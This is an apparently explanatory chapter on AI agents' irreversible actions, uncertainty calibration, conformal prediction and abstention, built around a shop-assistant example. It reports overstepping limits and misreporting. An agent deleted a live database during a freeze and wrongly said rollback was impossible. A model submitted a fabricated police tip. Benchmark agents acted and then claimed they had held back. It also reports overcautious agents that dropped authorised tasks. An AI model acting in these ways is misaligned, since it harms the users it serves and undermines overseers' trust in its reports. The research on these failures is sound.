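Some chat services let a sender delete a message from both sides of a conversation. Suppose the supplier reads the threat at 9:05 and the assistant deletes it at 9:10. Both accounts look as they did before it was sent, but he knows what it said. If he hadn't opened it, the deletion might have worked, though the assistant can rarely be sure that he didn't see a preview on his phone. If a mail program instead holds each message for 30 seconds before sending it, cancelling within that time fully restores the earlier state, because nothing has reached him.

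A refunded payment is usually a case of compensation. If the second supplier returns the $2,000 after a week, the balance is the same as before, but the shop has gone a week without the money and the supplier may have turned away another buyer. The payment's class depends on what the owner could rely on beforehand. It was R2 if a refund was guaranteed at a known cost, but at least R3 if the refund was at the supplier's discretion, even if he eventually paid back every dollar.

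People can also mistake a reversible action for an irreversible one. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. The agent deleted his live database anyway. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). He suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included the database.

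At least the data were recoverable, because a saved state existed and Lemkin had the authority to restore it. If he had believed the agent, he might still have lost them. When an agent says that an action is irreversible, or that it can undo one, it is only making a prediction. An operator can test both kinds of prediction by trying a recovery on a copy before an accident happens.

The documented rollback also discarded everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the agent's conversation history, so it could erase good work, as Waghmare and Sufi's file restorations did. The rollback restored Lemkin's data, but the incident was still serious. Replit's chief executive called it unacceptable and offered him a refund for the trouble, SFist (2025) reported. Replit also began separating the databases that agents use in development from live ones.

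### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page about a homicide, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named there. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page didn't describe a suspect.

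The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That judgement of severity seems right on the evidence so far, but the submission was still irreversible in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, because an outside organisation had received it and Anthropic had no authority to delete it.

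An agent has to classify an action before taking it, and nothing in the task indicated that the tip would end up as spam. A class that depended on the police's spam filter would be useless to an agent deciding whether to submit the tip. The objection that R4 is too strict, because a message that nobody reads changes nothing of importance, is reasonable only as a description of what happened.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. A false tip deletes nothing, so the ban on destructive submissions didn't clearly cover it. Labelling a messaging tool "non-destructive" creates a similar problem.

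An agent can also misjudge which step is final. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it several times because it expected a confirmation page to follow, according to Search Engine Journal. A different model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) reports that people must vet every tip before investigators follow it up, so the spam filter was not the only safeguard. If the tip had passed both, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a person who didn't exist before any correction arrived.

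## Estimating how uncertain a prediction is

Before taking an irreversible action, an agent needs to know how likely its forecast is to be wrong. Suppose the shop assistant predicts that if it threatens the supplier, there is a 50% chance he will ship by Friday. That number could reflect the assistant's ignorance about him, real unpredictability in his behaviour, or both. The prediction may also leave out something important.

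### Kinds of uncertainty

If a forecast is uncertain because the assistant knows little about the supplier, records of how he took earlier complaints would reduce the uncertainty. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with perfect records, for instance because the supplier responds to pressure on some days and not on others. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the difference matters in practice because a missing fact is a reason to look something up, while an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user.

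Comparing several simulators can separate the two. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. A yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of 1 bit at 50% and 0 when it is certain. For a set of equally plausible simulators,

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement.

If two simulators both predict 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and none of it comes from disagreement. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each prediction on its own has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement, which more data about the supplier could resolve. A single language model gives no second prediction to compare, so this calculation would treat all its uncertainty as unavoidable variation, even when the cause is a missing fact.

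Both terms leave out any possibility that no simulator represents. If the simulated supplier can only ship, refuse or ask for more time, he will never forward the threat to the shop's other suppliers in the simulation. Only outside information, such as real cases that the simulator got wrong, can reveal what is missing.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that came true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

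ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose the assistant gives 60 messages a 90% chance of approval, and the owner approves 45 of them (75%). It gives another 40 messages a 60% chance, and she approves 26 (65%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

If the owner approves 70% of all messages, an assistant that assigns 70% to every message has an ECE of zero but doesn't help her choose which ones to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Assigning confidences at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

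Lin and colleagues found an extreme case when a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did simulated household tasks. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be more confident when it was going to fail. A statistical correction cut its calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only by making its forecasts almost all the same. The AUROC rose to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

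### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and then estimate the chance that each finished solution was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% success on average and achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

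Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the ECE for GPT-5.2 Codex from 0.42 to 0.30. Simply rescaling its original estimates lowered the ECE to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it couldn't improve their AUROC of 0.58. The owner of such an agent would know that about a third of its solutions work, but would have little idea which ones.

Estimates made before any work began had a slightly higher AUROC for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. In one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible solution, but the solution failed. A rehearsal could mislead the shop assistant in the same way if a smooth simulated conversation removed a sensible doubt about the supplier.

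A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Lin and colleagues gave 300 research questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller, older Qwen2.5-32B. Gemini answered more of them correctly (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125). Qwen's calibration also shifted during the task, from 17 percentage points underconfident at the first step to 32 points overconfident at the sixth, which only 15 runs reached. An average over all steps hides this shift, which matters because agents often commit to something in the late steps.

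An agent also cannot find the probability that a whole plan will work by multiplying its confidence in each step, even if each forecast is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the supplier has a 50% chance of shipping by Friday and a 50% chance of accepting a discount. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that he does both. But if he will do both when he needs cash and neither when he doesn't, the chance is 50%. If he will ship by Friday only when he needs cash and accept the discount only when he doesn't, the chance is zero.

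### Agreement between runs and between simulators

Another approach is to run the task several times and check whether the results agree. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared this with other methods for five models on four sets of tool-using tasks, including those in τ²-bench. They used the best variant of each method for each model and set of tasks, which inflates every method's score. Agreement between the actions in different runs had an average AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.691 for asking the model to assess its own work and 0.628 for the probabilities it had assigned to its own words.

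No method worked in every setting. When a separate model was used to check whether the runs had reached the same outcome, the AUROC was 0.868 for one agent on airline tasks but 0.342 for another on telecom tasks. The second agent succeeded only 11% of the time, so its runs mostly reached the same outcome because they failed.

The simulated people may respond differently each time a rehearsal is rerun. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that their agreement scores therefore combine the agent's variation with the simulated user's. If ten rehearsals of the threat end in three different ways, the assistant may have written different messages, or the simulated supplier may have answered the same message differently. Rerunning the simulation with the same message would show how much of the variation comes from the supplier.

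Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Before starting the tasks, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study made the same forecast of success or failure for 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When the models were told to look for bugs in finished solutions, they agreed on just 44% of tasks, but 38% of the shared forecasts were right.

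Models with similar training tend to make similar errors, and then averaging them achieves little. If k simulators have errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k).

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten simulators reduces the variance by only 18%, and no number of them could reduce it by more than 20%. When simulators predict different outcomes, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement by itself is weak evidence, and it can even be a warning when the shared answer fits a known bias of language models, such as predicting that a supplier will respond politely to a threat.

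### Trained predictors of success

A developer can also train a predictor on past runs whose outcomes are known. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarised each run in 48 numbers that measured, for example, how the model's confidence in the words it generated changed from step to step. A simple statistical model converted these numbers into a probability of success. The table compares this method with stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam.

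| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, trained | AUROC, stated | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error almost disappeared but the AUROC barely rose, so the predictor had mainly learned how low to set its confidence overall. On the other two tests, it also became noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

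Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to state better probabilities. At each step the agent states a confidence c, and the outcome Y is later 1 for success or 0 for failure. Part of the agent's reward is

1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is p, the expected value of this reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. On simulated household tasks, this training reduced a small model's ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12.

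The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was less able to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones. An assistant trained this way might learn that threats to suppliers often go badly without learning to recognise which particular threat will. In Hathidara's tests on recorded runs, a predictor using only the step number and output length did at least as well as the trained confidence in two of three environments. A developer should check that a complicated predictor beats such a simple one.

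### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't try to make the model's probabilities accurate. It uses them to produce a shortlist that contains the right option at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Suppose the shop assistant wants to predict which of several actions the owner would choose. The common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The assistant collects 99 past cases in which the owner said what she wanted. It must not have used these cases to train the model.
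2. For each case, the model assigns a probability to every option. The case's score is 1 minus the probability of the option that she actually chose, so a high score means that her choice was a surprise.
3. The assistant sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and ε the permitted error rate. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
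4. In a new case, the assistant keeps every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the assistant keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. For a late delivery, the model might give 62% to a reminder, 23% to a phone call, 10% to a threat and 5% to ordering elsewhere. Only the reminder and the call reach 15%, so the assistant asks the owner to choose between them. If the reminder had 88%, no other option could reach 15%, and the assistant would send the reminder.

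The guarantee assumes that the new case is like the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, which puts the owner's choice on the shortlist. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces longer shortlists and more questions.

### Robots and agents that ask for help

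*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to decide when a robot should ask a person. Its system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four possible actions and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The robot acts if exactly one option passes the cutoff, and otherwise it asks. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, the actions for both bowls may pass the cutoff, and the robot would then ask.

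In a real office kitchen with a target of 85%, the robot using KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the robot chose correctly 62% of the time. With KnowNo, it completed 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not whether the arm can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, KnowNo still reached its target, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time.

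The steps of a longer task depend on one another, so the robot can't treat them as separate cases. KnowNo counts a whole task as one case and scores it by the step where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. In a test of sorting food on a table, the robot met its target of 75% but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also calibrates a robot planner on the worst step of each mission.

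Later work applied the method beyond robots. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several language models debate a question and the system combines their probabilities. If one answer remains, the system acts. Otherwise, it passes the shortlist to a person. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples an agent's answer repeatedly, ranks the answers by frequency and uses the calibration cases to decide how many to keep, so it needs no probabilities from the model.

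A calibration case whose right answer never appears among the samples gets an infinite score. With 99 cases and a target error rate of 10%, ten such cases make the 90th-lowest score infinite, so no shortlist of sampled answers can meet the target. The calculation can therefore expose possibilities that the model doesn't represent, if people supplied the right answers. KnowNo's fifth option serves a similar purpose, but only when the language model assigns it enough probability.

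### What the guarantee covers

The counting argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. If the 99 cases were all about routine reminders, they provide little evidence about a threat. The assumption also fails if suppliers change their behaviour because the assistant has started to threaten them.

The guarantee covers the choices of whoever supplied the answers. Ren and colleagues tested food sorting with a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts, so the success rate applies to that invented person's preferences. If a simulated owner labels the shop's 99 cases, the shortlist will contain the simulated owner's choice 90% of the time. If the simulated and real owners agree in 80% of cases, the shortlist could contain the real owner's choice as little as 70% of the time, because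 the 10% of misses and the 20% of disagreements may not overlap.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, the rate for the set the assistant collected will usually be between about 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cutoff to be 99% sure of reaching their target.

An overall accuracy rate can hide worse results for some people. If the shortlist is right for 95% of cases from a group that makes up four fifths of users, and for 70% of cases from everyone else, the overall rate is still 90%. This is a realistic risk because simulated customers were less accurate for some groups of speakers than for others. A separate cutoff for each group would help, but setting one requires enough real cases from that group.

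The agent can also be wrong more often than the average suggests when it acts alone. *From Debate to Decision* notes that a shortlist with one option may still be wrong, and that the guarantee doesn't apply separately to shortlists of each length. Suppose half the shortlists have one option, which is correct 84% of the time, while the longer ones include the correct option 96% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, but the agent is wrong in 16% of the cases where it acts without asking.

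### Correcting a simulation with real responses

A small sample of real responses can correct the average of a large simulated one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review several ways to do this. Suppose the shop wants to know how many of its customers would accept a later delivery. A model simulates 10,000 customers, and 70% accept. The owner then asks 200 real customers, and 58% accept, although the model predicted 69% for those same people. The model is 11 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 11 = 59%. In general,

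corrected average = average simulated response + average of (real − simulated) among the people who answered.

The correction can work even if the model is biased, as long as three main conditions hold. The people who answer must come from the same population as the simulated ones, or the researcher must know how to reweight them. The model must not have learned from their answers. There must be enough answers to measure the model's error reliably. Even then, the method removes bias across many large samples, but any one sample can still give a wrong estimate.

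So far, such corrections only slightly reduce the amount of human data researchers need. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data gave estimates no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have given. They also ask whether researchers who have enough human data to measure the model's error still need the simulation.

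Correcting a model's average error can still leave its estimates wrong for every group. If a model's estimates are 5 points too high for the younger 80% of customers and 35 points too high for the older 20%, its average error is 11 points. Subtracting 11 points from every estimate makes the estimates 6 points too low for younger customers and leaves them 24 points too high for older ones.

The shop also needs to correct estimates of what a message changes. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, set out how to do this for A/B tests, which compare two versions of something by showing each to different people. The researcher first uses human data to learn a function μ(x, y*), the average real response of people with characteristics x when the simulated response is y*. Applying μ to new simulated responses gives the estimated effect:

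effect = average μ(x, y*) under version B − average μ(x, y*) under version A.

This relies on two assumptions. Surrogacy means that once we know a person's characteristics and simulated response, knowing which version they saw adds no information about their real response. A threat violates this assumption if it angers real suppliers in a way that the simulated responses don't reflect. Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and real responses is the same in the new test as in the human data.

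Random variation in the simulator adds another error. In a simple linear version of the method, averaging K simulated responses per person multiplies the estimated effect by

V / (V + σ² / K),

where V is the variation in the simulator's underlying prediction among people with the same characteristics, and σ² is the random variation between its runs. If the two are equal, a single run per person gives half the true effect, and ten runs give about 91% of it.

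Persson and colleagues tested the method on an archive of experiments by the media site Upworthy. The uncorrected simulation produced an effect only 39% as large as the one measured in people, and a flexible correction eliminated the difference. Other simulations have exaggerated effects, so only human data can show whether a simulation's estimate should be raised or lowered.

A researcher can test surrogacy on past tests by checking whether the corrected predictions are right on average for each version separately. If they aren't, the assumption is false. Even if they are, it may not hold for a new kind of message. The shop owner may have years of replies to polite reminders, but if she has never threatened a supplier, she can't tell from those replies whether the correction works for a threat.

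## When to abstain, wait or take a smaller step

The shop assistant needs more than a probability to decide what to do. A 70% chance that the owner will approve may be enough to send a delivery reminder but far too low to send a threat. The assistant also has options besides sending the threat or dropping the matter.

### Ways of holding back

Abstention means declining to answer or act, with or without handing the decision to a person. Instead of sending the threat, the assistant could:

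- refuse, by telling the owner that it won't send the message;
- ask her for a missing fact, such as whether the contract lets her leave, and then decide for itself;
- defer, by giving her the draft and leaving the decision to her;
- delay, by keeping the draft until tomorrow, when the goods may have arrived;
- take a smaller step, such as sending a polite reminder.

The right choice depends on what the assistant lacks. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes three gaps. If someone tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah and how much. If it can't confirm that an earlier step worked, it should make one limited check and hand over to a person if that fails. If nobody has authorised a binding commitment, it should state what it is about to do and request approval. The threat falls into this last group, so rereading the order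 history wouldn't help.

### The threshold for acting

In 1970, Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c. If the system's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore answer only if 1 − p < c, which means

p > 1 − c.

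*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for abstaining, c, is 0.2, and the system answers only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 0.8. The system answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so the estimate only has to be accurate enough to show whether p is above the threshold.

The same reasoning works for actions. Let G be the gain if an action turns out to be right and L the loss if it turns out to be wrong, and let doing nothing be worth 0. Acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than 0 only if

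p > L / (G + L).

Suppose sending the threat gains the shop 100 if the threat is right and loses it 900 if the threat is wrong. The assistant should then prefer sending it to doing nothing only if p, the probability that the threat is right, is above 900 / 1,000 = 0.90. This is Chow's rule with c = 100 / 1,000 = 0.1, because doing nothing leaves the shop 100 below the best result and a wrong threat leaves it 1,000 below.

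The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of p. If the assistant is 95% confident in threats that are right 85% of the time, it expects to gain 50 from each but loses 50 on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. The shop could use one threshold for reminders and another for complaints, setting each at the value that would have worked best in past cases.

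### What a question is worth

Now suppose the assistant can ask the owner, who always answers correctly, and the time and interruption reduce the payoff by 5. If she says yes, the assistant sends the threat and gains 100; otherwise it does nothing. Asking is therefore worth pG − 5.

| Probability that the threat is right | Do nothing | Send it | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | −870 | −2 |
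| 0.50 | 0 | −400 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 99 | 94.9 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 100p > 5, so when p is above 0.05. It is better than sending the threat when the expected loss from a mistake, 900(1 − p), is more than 5, so when p is below about 0.994. The assistant should ask when p is between these two values. This includes p = 0.95, where it would be right to send the threat if it couldn't ask.

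An assistant could hardly ever establish that its probability of being right about a threat is above 0.994. Even if all its past threats had been right, it would need about 540 of them to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.56%, and the shop has never sent one. In practice, the assistant should always ask before sending a threat, whatever probability it calculates.

The same formula shows when not to ask. A question is most valuable when acting and doing nothing are equally good. Its value is then GL / (G + L), before subtracting the burden of asking. This maximum is 90 for the threat. For a reminder that gains 8 if it is welcome and loses 8 if it isn't, the maximum is 4, which is less than the burden of asking, so the assistant should send the reminder if p is above 0.5 and otherwise drop it. These values assume the owner never makes a mistake, and a question to a hurried or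 careless owner is worth less.

### Waiting for news

Sometimes the assistant can learn what it needs by waiting. Suppose the $2,000 deposit will leave the shop 300 better off if the second supplier delivers and 200 worse off if he doesn't, with equal chances. Paying now is worth

0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 200 = 50.

If the assistant waits a day, at a cost of 20, it will find out whether he has the goods. It then pays only if he does, so waiting is worth

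0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 130.

Paying now is the wrong choice even though its expected value is positive. Arrow and Fisher made this argument about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion that year. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

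Waiting would not help in the shop example if either condition were missing. If the deposit were fully refundable, the assistant could pay at once and cancel tomorrow if the news were bad, so waiting would only cost money. If no news were coming, waiting a day would just reduce the value of paying from 50 to 30.

Economists measure the benefit in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows how they are related. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits, which here is 130 − 30 = 100. The other measure, which Dixit and Pindyck developed for investments, is the net advantage of waiting over the best immediate choice, which here is 130 − 50 = 80. An assistant deciding whether to wait needs the second figure, because the first leaves out what is lost by delaying.

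Waiting can be worthwhile even if the news might be wrong. If tomorrow's report about the supplier is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 80, which beats paying now. At 60% it is worth only 30, and the assistant should pay today. The break-even point is 68%. The argument is simplest for all-or-nothing choices like this one. When a buyer can choose how much to commit, expecting to learn more isn't always a reason to commit less now.

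### Whether models abstain when they should

All this requires a model to notice when it lacks information it needs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models further trained to reason step by step did worse, abstaining 24% less on average. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented the missing fact and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can recognize that a problem is unsolvable without saying so in the answer.

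Those models are now old, but newer ones still guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and doesn't penalise abstention. On a scale from −100 to 100, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 22% wrongly and gives no definite answer to about 10%, so when it doesn't know, it guesses about twice as often as it abstains.

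This scoring also penalizes wrong guesses fairly lightly. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so the best threshold is 0.5. A model that had learned that threshold would still not be nearly cautious enough with the threat, which has a threshold of 0.90.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of abstention in agents so far. It has 263 pairs of sandboxed tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ only by one change that makes it wrong to continue. For example, an agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 document, but in one version the official registry lists the 2025 document as the approved one. The agent passes the pair only if it acts in the sound version and refuses or asks in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between them at random can expect to score at most 25%.

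The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Only Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining than at acting. The models were best at detecting that they lacked a suitable tool and worst at detecting conflicting evidence. In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light during the work, it had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent continued anyway.

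The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when the task was only to provide information. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will be more cautious because an action is irreversible.

In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took no critical action but failed to explain that anything was wrong. The shop would lose nothing immediately, though the owner might believe that the assistant had finished the task. In 2.6% of the runs, the agent acted first and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

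Progress at abstaining varies by developer. Across successive generations, Claude models improved by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at abstaining.

### Telling an agent that it may stop

The easiest remedy is to tell agents that they can quit a task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with ToolEmu's simulated tools. Telling the agents only this raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks.

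The small loss of helpfulness is weak evidence of what would happen in ordinary work, because Bonagiri and colleagues used tasks designed to go wrong. Most models already scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness on these tasks, so they lost little by quitting. A shop assistant that followed the instruction literally could hardly send an email, because it can never rule out every bad consequence.

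Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found this problem when they included tasks that the user had properly authorised. GPT-4o completed 79.2% of these tasks (19 of 24) without a cautious instruction, but only 4.2% (one task) with it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 29.2% even without the instruction. But GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models became both safer and more useful with it, so a developer has to test the effect on each model. Checks that ran outside the model before each tool call did better, blocking about 90% of the hazardous actions and letting through 75% to 92% of the authorised tasks. With only 24 authorised tasks, each task changes a completion rate by about four percentage points.

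An instruction can also make an agent abstain more without making it better at judging when it should. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fix 200 software bugs that somebody had already fixed. The agents changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. When the instructions told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first and allowed it to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, it correctly made no change in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug lowered the figure to 47.5%, so the improvement came from the permission to make no change.

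The same permission did harm when bugs were only partly fixed. GPT-5.4 mini left 77% of this broken code unchanged without the permission and 94% with it. In terms of Chow's rule, the instruction seems to have raised the threshold for acting more than it improved the estimate of p.

### Asking the right question at the right time

An agent can sometimes complete a task by asking the user a question instead of refusing, but many agents don't ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. That could be too late for the shop if the assistant had sent the message at the start.

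Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how well AI agents complete tasks when they must ask for missing or unclear details. They removed three to five essential details from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made them unclear. A simulated colleague supplied a detail only if the agent asked about it specifically. Four models completed 67% to 91% of the tasks when they had all the details from the start. When they had to ask, the best result was 39%, by Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks, and no model reached 10% on programming tasks.

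To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues scored the questions by combining precision P, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall R, the share of missing details that the agent obtained:

score = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that asks 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, and obtains 80% of the details scores only 14.5%. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, mainly because GPT-5.4 rarely asked about the right missing details.

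An agent may need to begin the reversible part of a job before it knows what to ask, so asking everything at the start isn't a solution. Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could see only the task description. The shop assistant should read the order history and draft the message first, then ask the owner its questions before sending anything.

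Training seems to help more than instructions do. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the right answer. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), another trained system, asks a question about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judges whether a question is needed 84% of the time.

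### When holding back is the mistake

So far doing nothing has been worth 0, but it can also cause irreversible harm. If the shop will lose its Christmas sales unless the goods arrive this week, silence has a cost D, and the threshold for acting falls to

(L − D) / (G + L).

With D = 400, the probability above which the assistant should prefer the threat to silence falls from 0.90 to 0.50. Waiting carries a similar risk, because the second supplier may sell his goods to someone else overnight. If the chance of that is r, waiting to pay the deposit is worth 150(1 − r) − 20, which is more than the 50 from paying now unless r is above about 53%. Stopping halfway can be the worst option, as with the cancelled flights, so an agent should settle its doubts before the first step it can't undo.

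Abstaining too often makes an assistant useless, and the owner may stop reading its questions. The formula for the value of a question limits this, because an assistant using it won't ask about messages that could do little harm. But the formula works only if somebody sets reasonable values for G, L and the owner's time. An assistant that overestimates every possible loss will ask about everything.

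A confident mistake is harder to guard against, because a threshold catches only the errors the model is unsure about. Suppose the assistant relies on a simulated supplier who is always polite, so the assistant is 99.9% sure that a threat will work. It will send the threat without asking, even if the penalty for asking is lowered from 5 to 1. The owner needs a rule that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as requiring the assistant to ask before it sends a supplier any irreversible message. Real reactions can also expose the mistake, if the assistant can gather some before it commits to an action.

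### Small trials and delayed sending

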